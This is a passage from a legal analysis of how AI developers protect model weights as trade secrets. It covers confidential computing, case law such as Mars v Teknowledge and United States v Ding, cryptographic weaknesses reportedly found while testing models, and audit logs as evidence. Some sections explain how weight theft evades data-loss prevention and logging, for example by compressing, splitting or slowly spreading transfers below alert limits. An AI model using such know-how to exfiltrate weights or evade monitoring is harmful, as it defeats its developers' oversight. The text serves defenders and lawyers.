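NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* applies these steps to a model that a developer sends to someone else's servers. The developer ships the encrypted model with an encrypted virtual machine. The server operator launches the machine on approved hardware and controls whether the service is available, but never receives the model key. NVIDIA requires every component with access to readable weights, including the software that serves the model, to run inside the attested boundary. It also tells developers to keep keys and model data out of logs. In October 2026, the company added a version aimed at frontier developers for dedicated servers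 at outside cloud providers, according to Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference with the security company Pattern Labs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* lists model-weight security as one of two main reasons to adopt the technique. The accompanying *Confidential Inference Paper* covers both chips with built-in support and a way to connect a protected area on the main processor to an AI chip. But Anthropic described this as technology it was "researching and building". A defendant would ask whether the design was running on the day of the theft, which a published paper cannot show.

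Cohere launched a commercial service in September 2026 (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*) that is designed to keep customers' prompts private, even from Cohere. Cohere's *Security Model* explains that without confidential computing, the company supplying the infrastructure can read anything in the host's memory. Confidential computing can also shield weights from that company, but a developer that wants to use it as evidence should make sure its release policy and records cover the weights as well as the prompts.

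### Mars v. Teknowledge

In all these designs, the weights stay on machines that the developer or its contractual partners run. By contrast, the England and Wales High Court's *Mars UK Ltd v Teknowledge Ltd* (1999) concerns encrypted information inside a product anyone can buy.

Mars made the devices in coin-operated machines that measure a coin and decide whether it is genuine. Working out the acceptable measurements for each country's coins took extensive experiments. In a model called the Cashflow, Mars stored the results on a reprogrammable chip and used encryption to restrict access to them. It wanted to make reverse engineering impossible but could not do so at a reasonable cost. Authorized service companies hired a tool from Mars to update the devices for new coins. Mars charged £9.50 for each device updated, while a new device cost about £30. Teknowledge, a small company, worked out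 how to get past the encryption and offered updates itself.

Mars sued for infringement of copyright and database right and for breach of confidence, the claim that English law then used for trade secrets. Teknowledge conceded the copying but relied on a defense for spare parts and repairs. Mr Justice Jacob rejected that defense, so Mars won on copyright and database right, but it lost on confidence.

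Mars argued that encryption is equivalent to a notice reading "confidential". SCL's *Mars and Bars on Software Protection* found the argument attractive at first glance, and it was helped by Teknowledge's admission that it knew Mars had meant the encryption to keep people out. Jacob still rejected it on two grounds. First, the information was not confidential, since anyone could buy a Cashflow and anyone with the right skills could decrypt its contents. He said it was "neither here nor there" that few people had those skills. Second, a person who discovers encryption learns that the maker would prefer to keep him out, but this does not place him under a duty to the maker. Jacob distinguished telephone tapping, where the snooper uses surreptitious means, from taking apart a machine one owns. He doubted that even an express warning would have overridden the buyer's right to find out how the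 machine worked. When dividing the legal costs, he called the confidence claim "only barely reasonable".

He added, however, that anyone who stole the unencrypted data directly from Mars would still be liable, because Mars had never published it in that form and the thief would have skipped the labor of reverse engineering.

An American court would probably agree with Jacob about the buyer, since the federal statute excludes reverse engineering from improper means. It might disagree about whether the information was still secret before Teknowledge broke the encryption. The American definition covers only information that others cannot readily find out by proper means, so the difficulty of breaking the encryption matters. If a skilled team needs a year to do it, the owner has a good argument that the contents were a trade secret during that year.

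### Servers, devices and customers' machines

*Mars* hardly helps someone who takes weights from a developer's own servers. Nobody can buy those servers, so the taker has to break in or abuse authorized access, which the encryption is meant to prevent.

A company that sells a phone, car or robot with encrypted weights inside is in Mars's position. The buyer owns the device and may take it apart. A protected area in the chip makes this harder but does not make it unlawful under trade-secret law. The developer may also be worse off than Mars, which could fall back on copyright and database right, because it is unclear whether copyright covers weights. A developer that puts its best model on consumer devices therefore depends on nobody breaking the encryption. On Jacob's reasoning, it could still sue an employee who copied the unencrypted file from its offices.

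A bank that runs a model on its own machines falls between these cases. Jacob stressed that the buyer of a Cashflow had no relationship with Mars beyond the purchase. The bank has signed a license, in which the developer can require confidentiality, forbid reverse engineering and keep ownership of the copy. The license therefore gives the bank a duty of confidence that the Cashflow buyer did not have. Encryption and attestation protect the weights from people who never signed the license. Someone who buys one of the bank's old disks finds only encrypted data and cannot get the key from the key service.

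The security company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard for such arrangements, the Weight Custody Manifest, which ties weights to approved hardware. But its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). For now, adopting the standard is better evidence that a developer intended to protect its weights than that the protection works.

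### When a weakness becomes known

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to take several years to move their own systems to these standards, but now plan to finish by the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Three days before the statement, the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, had joined two other agencies in urging industry to upgrade, while also seeing no "immediate and widespread threat".

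Outsiders have had to guess which methods are weak. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected some of the guesses. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that officials had briefed, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are affected. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that researchers had broken P-256, a widely used elliptic curve.

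RSA and elliptic curves are public-key methods. If the guesses are right, weights at rest are the least exposed, because AES is not a public-key method. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported a better attack on AES, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Weights in transit are more exposed, because machines commonly use public-key methods to agree on the temporary key. Confidential computing is also more exposed, because chips commonly sign their attestation reports with elliptic-curve keys. An attacker who could forge that signature could pose as a protected area and request the key to the weights.

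If a thief had exploited one of these weaknesses in early 2026, a court would judge the owner's measures as of that date. The owner could hardly have known of the weakness then, and using encryption that governments and banks also trusted would very probably have been reasonable.

After the warnings of December 2026, a defendant can argue that the developer knew enough to act, but existing encryption did not immediately become unreasonable. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official whom Soghoian cites, called the matter a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down. Under Posner's approach, that expense and risk count in the developer's favor for a while. A developer should be safe if it has a migration plan with set dates that starts with the systems that release the keys to its weights.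 A developer that has done nothing by 2028 would have a much harder time defending its measures, particularly because NIST is preparing an earlier retirement date for the older methods.

Industry practice is also changing. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster transition to quantum-resistant encryption. In its detailed guidance, the NSA tells operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used. The guidance is aimed mainly at classified and military networks and their contractors (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*), so most AI developers can reply that it was not written for them. A developer that has not finished migrating can still point to its preparation. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant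 encryption*, describes the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness.

Anthropic and OpenAI are in a more awkward position than their competitors because they knew about these weaknesses first. If someone exploits one to steal their weights, the defendant will ask in discovery when each company learned of the weakness and what it changed in response. The companies say they have tightened security around their most capable models, which is a good start to an answer, but the defendant can also hold them to the deadline they set.

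*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a release in which the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Someone who recorded an encrypted transfer of weights in 2025 might be able to read it in 2028. A court would then have to decide whether the taking happened when the transfer was recorded or when it was decrypted. The earlier date would favor the developer, because by the time of decryption newer models might have made the stolen one much less valuable.

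None of this matters much if an engineer stole the weights by copying them in readable form with his own account. An outdated key exchange would then be about as irrelevant as the caged servers were in *Turret Labs*.

### Leaving out confidential computing

At the end of 2026, leaving out confidential computing would probably not count heavily against a developer. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts where AI security most needed progress. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. A defendant could cite the ranking to show that experts consider the technique important. But the developer could reply that the experts were listing work still to be done. The developer could also note that confidential computing was not among their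 top six for cost-effectiveness, which is closer than importance to what Posner asked about.

The developer's reply will weaken as confidential computing becomes cheaper and easier to use. Biderman and colleagues found that it added negligible delay when the model was large enough. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and Tencent already offer protected virtual machines, and that developers no longer have to write special software for them. In *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, the Substack writer perfectforward expects such systems to become the default and calls them an important step toward SL5, the highest level on RAND's weight-security scale.

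An owner also cannot fully justify omitting a precaution by showing that few competitors use it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a negligence case, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radio receivers, even though the industry had not generally adopted them. In a trade-secret case, the court instead decides whether the owner did enough to deserve protection, but a defendant could make a similar argument once a precaution is cheap and widely available.

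How much the omission matters also depends on where the weights are. A developer that runs its model in its own data center, with 40 authorized readers, would use confidential computing mainly against its own administrators, who have already signed agreements. A developer that rents servers from several small cloud companies, under contracts that say little about confidentiality, has much more to explain, because it has let strangers run machines that hold the weights in readable form in memory when it could have rented machines that prevent this.

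## Audit logs and how security practice is proved in court

An audit log is a time-stamped record of who did what on a system. Access controls and encryption keep most people away from model weights, and an audit log lets the owner find out afterward who opened the file. Rockwell required engineers to sign out each drawing, which created a simple paper log, but the log did not track the copies that engineers and machine shops made.

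### What a log entry records

When an account opens a weight file, the storage system logs the time, the account, the machine's network address, the file's name and version, the action (such as reading or deleting), the amount of data sent, and whether the system allowed the request. A careful developer also logs the number of the approved access request, so that an investigator can compare what the user did with the purpose the user gave.

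Most log entries are harmless. Each server reads the whole weight file before it starts handling customer requests, so a popular model generates thousands of routine entries. An investigator looks for exceptions, such as a read by an engineer's personal account or a copy sent to a machine that is not on the approved list.

Once a server has loaded the weights into memory, a program can copy them from there without leaving a trace in the storage log, so the developer also has to log the programs that run on the server and its outgoing connections. Default settings can also leave gaps. Amazon's cloud logging service, CloudTrail, records administrative changes automatically, but records reads of individual stored files only if the customer turns that feature on and pays for it. Logs also identify the account used rather than the person using it, so if a thief signs in with an engineer's stolen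 credentials, even an accurate log would attribute the thief's actions to the engineer.

### Making a log hard to alter

A thief with administrator access will try to delete the log entries that show the theft. The simplest defense is to send each entry immediately to a separate system run by different people. That system can use storage where nothing can be changed or erased until a set period has passed.

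Developers can also chain the entries together with cryptographic fingerprints. If the entries are e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, and H is the function that computes a fingerprint, the system stores h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃) and so on. Each fingerprint depends on its own entry and all earlier ones, so editing the fifth entry changes the fifth fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute them all, so the system regularly sends its latest fingerprint to an outside party or signs it with a key that the log's administrators cannot use. If the system arranges the fingerprints as a tree, an examiner can check one entry among a billion using only about 30 fingerprints.

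The chain shows that nobody changed an entry after the system wrote it, but not that the system recorded everything, because an intruder may switch logging off first. If the system writes a test entry every minute, missing entries will reveal such a gap. Many logging systems also sign their fingerprints with RSA or elliptic-curve keys, methods in which outsiders suspect Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses. A defendant could therefore suggest that somebody forged a log, though this argument would be weak without evidence that someone had the means and a reason to do it.

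### Data-loss prevention

Data-loss prevention software monitors transfers out of a network and flags or blocks those that break a rule. Some of it runs on staff laptops, where it can detect a file going to a USB drive or a personal cloud account, and some runs at the edge of the network, where it inspects outgoing traffic. The rules usually match recognizable content, such as credit-card numbers, the word "confidential" or the fingerprint of a listed document. They work badly for weights, because a weight file contains no words to search for and its fingerprint changes if a thief compresses, encrypts or splits it.

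The size of a transfer is harder to disguise. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. Transferring it at 100 megabits per second takes almost 18 hours, which gives the security team time to notice and cut the connection. A thief who first rounds each weight to half a byte has to move only 200 gigabytes, which takes about four and a half hours, but ends up with a somewhat worse model. The thief can also spread the transfer over several weeks. To catch this, the software adds up the logged transfers for each account and raises an alert when the total passes a limit.

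A rule that blocks large transfers is better evidence of reasonable measures than a rule that only raises an alert, because it works even when nobody is monitoring the system. An alert also creates a record of what the company could have known and when.

### Logs as a precaution and as proof

Logging discourages theft only if staff know about it. A notice on the access-request form can tell researchers that the company records each time someone opens the weights, which also reminds them that the weights are secret. But logging alone has not been enough. The owner in *Freedom Capital* tracked access to its database and still failed to get an injunction.

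A company gains little by logging its model weights the same way it logs everything else. The Sedona Conference, a nonprofit that writes guidance for judges and lawyers, has drafted a commentary on trade-secret trials. According to IP Update's summary of the draft, recent cases suggest that general cybersecurity protections may be insufficient if the owner has not tied them to the particular secrets in dispute. A developer can meet that objection by giving the weights their own alerts and naming the people who must respond to them.

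Logs are more valuable as proof that somebody took the weights. An entry showing that an engineer copied 800 gigabytes to an unapproved machine a week before leaving for a rival would be the kind of direct proof that Rockwell lacked. It would be evidence against the engineer, but it would not show that the new employer knowingly acquired or used the weights. The same gap defeated xAI's suit against OpenAI.

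### Logs that nobody reads

An audit log that nobody reads keeps most of its value as proof, since an examiner can study it years later if the company still has it. It is a much weaker secrecy measure, because an unread log does not help anyone stop a theft.

The closest case is *Yellowfin Yachts v. Barker Boatworks*, in which a company knew about a taking and did little. Seyfarth's *Crisis Control* (2025) recounts that an executive at the boat builder downloaded hundreds of files on his last day and went on to found a competitor. Yellowfin had given him access although he refused to sign a confidentiality agreement, and had encouraged him to keep information on his own laptop and phone. It never asked him to delete the files after he left. The Eleventh Circuit found that Yellowfin had not taken reasonable steps. A developer with unread logs can at least say that, unlike Yellowfin, it did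 not know. The defendant will reply that the developer would have known if it had looked, particularly if the developer committed in its handbook to a weekly review that nobody carried out. The defendant can usually put the handbook in evidence as the developer's own statement.

An owner that does not read its logs can also lose its right to sue. The federal statute gives the owner three years to sue, starting when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it through reasonable diligence. A defendant could argue that an alert in the owner's own system started that period. In *Elite Semiconductor v. Anchor Semiconductor* (2025), according to Seyfarth, a California federal court held that the period begins when the owner discovers any evidence of misappropriation, even if it cannot yet prove its claim.

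An owner that wants an emergency order has to move even faster, and good logs help by shortening its investigation. The judge in *Pliteq* called a delay of about two months a close question but did not hold it against the company. In *iTalent v. Kotha* (2025), another judge accepted that the owner had needed time to investigate thoroughly.

Developers can now use AI models to read logs that are too long for people to review. If a developer wants to tell jurors that an AI tool classified a transfer as theft, it will have to defend the tool's reliability. A proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would apply the tests for expert testimony to such output. The committee responsible sent the proposal back for more study in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says the rule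 could not take effect for more than three years. For now, a developer would do better to use the tool to find suspicious entries and have a human examiner explain them in court.

### Getting a log into evidence

Before jurors can see a log, the owner has to authenticate it by showing that it is what the owner says it is. Companies used to have to send a live witness to describe the logging system. Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* has instead let a qualified person certify in writing that the log came from an electronic system "that produces an accurate result". Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains that the rule combines an older way of proving a system's accuracy with the certificates companies already used for business records.

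ComplexDiscovery reports that the rule-makers give the example of an operating system's automatic list of USB devices connected to a computer, which is similar to a log of access to model weights. According to LexBlog, the certificate for that list would have to describe how the operating system records a connection, why the result is accurate, and how the printout reflects the stored data. For weights, an engineer would explain how the storage service creates an entry when an account reads the file, how the system sets its clock, and how the entry reaches the archive. Joseph's *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* explains that the certificate must contain information and not just conclusions, so a bare statement that the log is accurate is not enough. The owner must also give the other side the certificate and the log in advance. In a criminal trial, the defendant may object that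 the Constitution gives him the right to question the person who signed the certificate.

Rule 902(14) does the same for copies of data. The examiner computes the fingerprints of the original and the copy and certifies that they match. An owner would use this process to authenticate a copy of its logs or an image of a suspect's laptop. Comparing fingerprints can also show whether a file on that laptop is the owner's weight file, but only if nobody has altered the file, since changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. If the taker has trained the model further, an expert has to compare the two sets of weights layer by layer. Training starts from random values, so two companies that train models separately will not end up with nearly identical weights by chance.

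The other obstacle is hearsay, a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof that what it says is true. Many judges do not treat an automatic log entry as hearsay, because no person made the statement. The Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning to map coordinates generated by Google Earth in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). But logs also contain people's words, such as a researcher's reason for requesting access or an analyst's note that an alert was a false alarm. For these, the owner can use the business-records exception in *Rule 803*, which requires that someone with knowledge made the record at about the time of the event and that the company made and kept such records as a regular practice. The judge can still exclude a record if the opponent shows that it is untrustworthy. A report that a company writes for a lawsuit is unlikely to qualify. In *Palmer v. Hoffman*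 (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railroad's interview with its engineer after an accident as a record made in the regular course of business.

Rule 803(7), in *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, also lets a party use the absence of an entry to prove that something did not happen, if the company regularly recorded events of that kind. A developer could use its logs to show that nobody approved a transfer of the weights outside the company, and so that a rival's copy did not come from an authorized transfer. This argument depends on complete logging, because a missing entry proves very little if the company recorded reads on only half of its storage.

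### Lost logs in FinancialApps v. Envestnet

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when a party should have kept electronic data for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order what is needed to cure the harm. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the data before telling jurors to presume that the data was unfavorable.

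In *FinancialApps, LLC v. Envestnet, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware applied this rule to an access log. FinancialApps had licensed Risk Insight, a program that builds financial profiles of credit applicants, to Envestnet's subsidiary Yodlee. In May 2019, FinancialApps began to suspect that the two companies were using the program to develop a competing product. Risk Insight ran in a cloud account that the defendants controlled and sent a log of its activity to Papertrail, an outside logging service where they also held the account. The log recorded who used the program, which features they used, and whether anyone copied data out of it.

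On June 13, 2019, Yodlee's general counsel told staff at both companies to preserve everything relevant. FinancialApps sued on July 17. By July 23 the defendants had canceled their Papertrail account, which would have cost $395 a month to keep, without making a backup. Papertrail later deleted the archive, perhaps 300 gigabytes covering a full year.

Chad Stover, the court-appointed special master, concluded that the logs would probably have been "some of the best evidence" of any misuse of Risk Insight by the defendants, and would probably have cleared them if they had done nothing wrong. He inferred intent because the defendants had disregarded their own preservation notice, backed up other data but not the logs, and canceled the service within days of the lawsuit. Judge Jennifer Hall adopted his report in full in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Sanctions Envestnet for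 Deleted Data in Trade Secrets Suit* (2025). Jurors will hear about the deletion and may, but need not, presume that the logs were unfavorable to the defendants, as InvestmentNews' *Court sanctions Envestnet, Yodlee for destroying evidence in trade secret case* explains.

FinancialApps designed a good log but left the only copy with the companies it later sued. A developer that lets a bank run its model weights on the bank's machines should also have every log entry sent to the developer's own storage.

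Rule 37(e) applies equally to trade-secret owners. Many companies automatically delete logs after a few months to save money, but a developer that suspects a theft has to stop the deletion. Stover distinguished automatic deletion from the defendants' conduct, citing a case in which a judge found no intent. But if an owner carelessly loses its logs, the court may still let the defendant tell jurors about the loss.

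FinancialApps also could not produce a confidentiality agreement that it said it had. It had sent a document that its expert said contained key trade secrets to an outside contractor, Christian Dye. The company said that Dye had signed the agreement first, but that it was kept only on paper and disappeared during an office move. The defendants doubted that it had ever existed. Hall declined to sanction FinancialApps, but the company still has to persuade a jury while relying on an agreement it cannot produce. Agreements predicted success better than any other measure in Almeling and colleagues' study, so a developer should keep them at least as carefully as its logs.

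### Who testifies about security

The main witness on a developer's security is usually its head of security or a senior engineer, who testifies from personal knowledge. Before trial, the defendant can also require the company to name someone to answer questions on its behalf. That person has to find out what the company knows, such as how many accounts could read the weights on the day of the theft.

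Small inaccuracies in testimony about security can hurt a party's case. FinancialApps also accused the defendants of destroying test versions of Risk Insight. One of its witnesses, Mr. Priegues, testified in a deposition that the company had used a security tool called Vault to seal off access to all versions of the program. In a later declaration, he said that sealing did not affect access to the cloud environments or their data. Stover believed the deposition. He found that FinancialApps had not shown that the defendants controlled the data after the sealing, and he thought it unfair to blame them for failing to preserve systems that FinancialApps had locked them out of.

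An outside expert may also give opinions if the judge finds it more likely than not that those opinions rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A security expert can explain what each control prevents, compare the developer with similar companies, and estimate what a missing precaution would have cost. Judges generally do not let experts tell jurors what the law requires or whether a party complied with it. This limit is hard to draw because "reasonable" is both an everyday word and the statutory standard, and the judge in *United States v. Ding* had to rule on testimony from James Pooley, a prominent trade-secret lawyer. An expert can safely testify that most comparable developers require a second approval, but testimony that the developer's measures satisfied the statute will probably draw an objection.

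### Instructions to the jury

*Trade Secret Case Management Judicial Guide* (Menell, Almeling and colleagues, 2023) offers federal judges sample jury instructions for trade-secret trials. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, published the guide, but judges do not have to follow it. Under its sample instruction on secrecy, an owner need not take "extreme and unduly expensive measures" but must make a reasonable attempt to limit the information to people who have a reason to know it and who understand that it is confidential. Jurors may consider the information's value, the risk of "unintended disclosure", and how much a precaution would have cost or hindered the business.

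This is close to Posner's balance of cost and benefit, with his concern about notice added. The value of the weights can help or hurt a developer, since jurors may expect more protection for a file that cost billions of dollars to produce. The phrase "unintended disclosure" describes a mislaid drawing better than a deliberate attack, so a defendant who wants jurors to consider the threat from foreign intelligence services would have to ask for different wording. Under another sample instruction, information can remain a trade secret even if someone gets around the measures protecting it, so a successful theft of the weights does not prove that the security was unreasonable.

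The guide puts the burden of proof on the owner, so the owner loses any issue on which the evidence is evenly balanced. It also suggests that jurors decide separately on each claimed secret. A developer that sues over weights, training code and research notes may therefore have to prove reasonable measures for each. The Sedona Conference's own model instructions, published in May 2026, include one on reasonable measures, according to Cooley's *Sedona Conference Publishes Model Jury Instructions on DTSA's 10th Anniversary* (2026).

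### Comet v. XP Power

A mistake in one jury instruction can undo a trial. In the Ninth Circuit's *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), three engineers left Comet for XP Power with thousands of confidential files, and within nine days they delivered complete designs and a development plan. The jury also heard a recorded call in which one of them, while still at Comet, offered a headhunter a "crew" and a ready-made product design, and it awarded Comet $40 million.

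Comet sued XP Power under both federal and California law. Federal law requires the owner of a trade secret to prove that others could not easily have found the information by proper means, while California law requires the defendant to prove that it could have. Comet dropped its California claims in the middle of the trial, but the judge left the burden of proof on XP Power, so the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial.

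The majority opinion does not discuss reasonable measures. That requirement appears in the same statutory definition, and the owner already had to prove it, so *Comet* changes little for this element. The case is more useful for showing the limits of logs, which can record what a defendant took but not whether others could readily discover the secret. The appeals court wrote that this second question "has nothing to do with the defendant's real-world conduct". Comet's lawyers had answered XP Power's expert mainly by pointing out what XP Power had taken, and left much of his testimony about public patents and reverse engineering unrebutted. A developer with flawless logs could make the same mistake, so it also needs a witness to explain why nobody could work out the weights from the model's answers. That should be easier than it was for Comet, whose claimed secrets included the dimensions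 of parts that anyone could measure in competing products. The witness will still need to be careful, because in 2024 researchers recovered one layer from each of two older OpenAI models through ordinary queries.

### Reports on a breach

After a theft, a developer will usually hire a forensic firm to investigate. The firm's report may list every weakness the thief exploited, so the defendant will ask for it. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and the work-product rule protects documents a party prepares because of litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so the defendant can still obtain the logs.

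Companies often have their lawyers hire the forensic firm, hoping to protect its report from disclosure in lawsuits. This failed for Capital One, a bank that suffered a large data breach in 2019. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant, and after the breach its outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same services. Capital One later gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, finding that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit.

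The law firm Clark Hill lost the same argument in Washington in 2021. A client, the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui, sued after hackers took his information from the firm's systems. Clark Hill said that its usual security company had investigated for business purposes while a second company, Duff & Phelps, worked for its lawyers. Judge James Boasberg found little evidence that the first company had done a separate investigation. Clark Hill had also shared the Duff & Phelps report, which contained detailed security advice, with its IT staff and the FBI. Target had succeeded with a similar arrangement in 2015, but it had actually run two investigations.

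An owner that sues over stolen weights will also have to disclose much of its forensic examiner's work if it wants the examiner to tell jurors how the thief got in. It can have one team write an account of the theft for use in court and another advise its lawyers privately on weaknesses, but, as in *Clark Hill*, the two teams' work must actually be separate.

### Fixes after the theft

After a theft, a developer will tighten its security, and the defendant will want to present the new measures as an admission that the old ones were inadequate. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars evidence of later precautions when a party offers it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defective product or the need for a warning. The rule exists so that people do not put off repairs for fear of what a jury will think.

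No leading decision appears to settle whether Rule 407 covers an owner's secrecy measures. A defendant can argue that it does not, because failing to protect one's own secret is neither negligence toward someone else nor culpable conduct. The owner can answer that the reason for the rule applies just as strongly, and can cite *Pastor v. State Farm* (2007), a contract dispute in which Posner applied the rule to an insurer that had rewritten an unclear clause in its policies. The owner probably has the better argument but should not depend on it.

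Rule 407 has exceptions even where it applies. Suppose the hypothetical developer suffers a theft and, a month later, cuts read access from 1,500 people to 40. The rule might keep that change from the jury. But if the head of security testifies that research would have been impossible with so few readers, the defendant can bring up the change to contradict him. The rule also does not cover evidence of weaknesses that the company found before the theft but did not fix.

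### Proving security without exposing it

A developer has to describe its security measures to prove that they were reasonable, and the description could help the next thief. For example, a thief who knows the limit that triggers an alert could plan to stay below it.

Judges use protective orders to restrict who may see the documents that the parties exchange. The strictest orders usually limit access to outside lawyers and approved experts, so the rival's own engineers never see the documents. In trade-secret cases, Section 1835 of the federal criminal code also directs judges to make the orders needed to keep trade secrets confidential. Before allowing disclosure of anything the owner says is a trade secret, a judge must give the owner a chance to explain under seal why it should stay confidential. Security settings might not be trade secrets, but the civil rules also allow protective orders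 for other confidential commercial information.

Secrecy is harder to keep at trial because trials are normally public. The head of security can tell the jury in open court that the company limits outgoing transfers, and give the exact limit in a sealed exhibit.

Sealing too much can also backfire. In *Comet*, XP Power wanted to show that another company, Advanced Energy, owned some of the secrets. Its evidence included a sensor that one of the engineers had worked on at Advanced Energy before joining Comet. Comet replied that it had claimed only its own version of this kind of sensor, yet it had removed even the sensor's name from the public briefs as too sensitive. In a separate memorandum, the Ninth Circuit upheld the exclusion of XP Power's evidence. Judge David Hamilton dissented, writing that Comet's insistence on hiding the name made its argument ring "hollow". A developer that seals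 the name of a standard security product could draw the same criticism.

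## Google's security measures before a jury in United States v. Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential documents about the company's AI data centers while setting up a business in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that the documents were not trade secrets, partly because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. The case is the closest test so far of whether an AI developer's security measures were reasonable, although none of the secrets were model weights.

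### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers. The seven categories of trade secrets in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) cover hardware and software for training and running models. Three concern the tensor processing unit, an AI chip that Google designed. Two concern the machines and software that Google built around another company's graphics processors, and two concern a network card that moves data between servers.

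Such documents are harder to guard than model weights because the engineers who build data centers have to read them, which gave Google a reason to allow many people access. Researchers, by contrast, can use a model without having a copy of its weights.

According to the government's count, reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Ding uploaded 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal cloud account between spring 2022 and spring 2023. Prosecutors alleged that 105 of them contained trade secrets. In June 2022, a few weeks after the first upload, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software that makes thousands of AI chips work together. He did not tell Google about either company. That November he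 pitched Zhisuan on a Beijing stage, according to The Wire China (2026), whose reporter attended the trial.

### The measures in the indictment

Prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Google took reasonable measures to protect its trade secrets. They listed those measures in paragraphs 8 to 14 of the indictment, starting with building security. Google employed security guards, put cameras at most entrances, and required a badge to enter. It further restricted access to some floors and required employees to escort their guests.

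Google identified and authenticated every device before letting it connect to the company's network, and required two-factor sign-in for all work accounts. A data-loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers. Google also logged what employees did on the network, including file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox.

Google combined badge records, sign-in records and network addresses in one database. Automated tools and human analysts checked this data for signs of malicious activity. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another, the system would generate an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team. Google also automatically limited network access for employees traveling to certain countries, including China.

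Every employee signed an agreement to hold Google's confidential information "in strict confidence", to use it only for Google's benefit, and to keep no copies after leaving. Ding signed his in February 2019, about three months before he started work. He also signed a code of conduct requiring staff to help keep trade secrets secret. All employees took information-security training, including modules on trade secrets, when they joined and periodically afterward.

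This list is much longer than those of the losing owners in *Negative* and *Freedom Capital*, and it combines technical controls with the signed agreements that judges look for. But most of the measures covered the whole company, which invites the objection from *Opus* that the owner did nothing to set its secrets apart. Only paragraph 11 describes a measure specific to the secrets in the case. It alleges that Google let only employees whose job duties related to the subject access them, an application of least privilege. The defense's most damaging figure at trial contradicted this allegation.

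### Nineteen months of uploads

Google's logs recorded Ding's uploads from the beginning, but the company did not discover them until December 29, 2023, more than 19 months after the first one. Security staff explained at trial how much data they had to search. According to The Wire China, one monitoring system records about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and the software that tracks uploads and downloads on company devices records 6 million events a day.

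At that rate, the tracking software would have recorded about 2 billion transfers between Ding's first upload and his last. If each of his documents counted as one transfer, he made about one in every 1.7 million. Nobody could read that many entries, so Google relied on software to pick out the suspicious ones. Matt Linton, a member of the security team, testified that Ding had copied material in a way that removed identifying details, such as who wrote a document and where it was stored. The software used those details to flag transfers.

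The volume of data is a better excuse for Google missing one upload than for missing a year of them. Software can add up each account's transfers to personal storage without recognizing any particular document, although it would also flag employees who back up their own photographs. The same check would work better for weights because they take up more space. Even at one megabyte per page, Ding's 14,000 pages come to 14 gigabytes, less than 2% of the 800-gigabyte model in the earlier example.

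To explain why they had missed Ding, Google's staff also had to describe in open court a gap in the company's monitoring.

### The closed investigation and the outside tip

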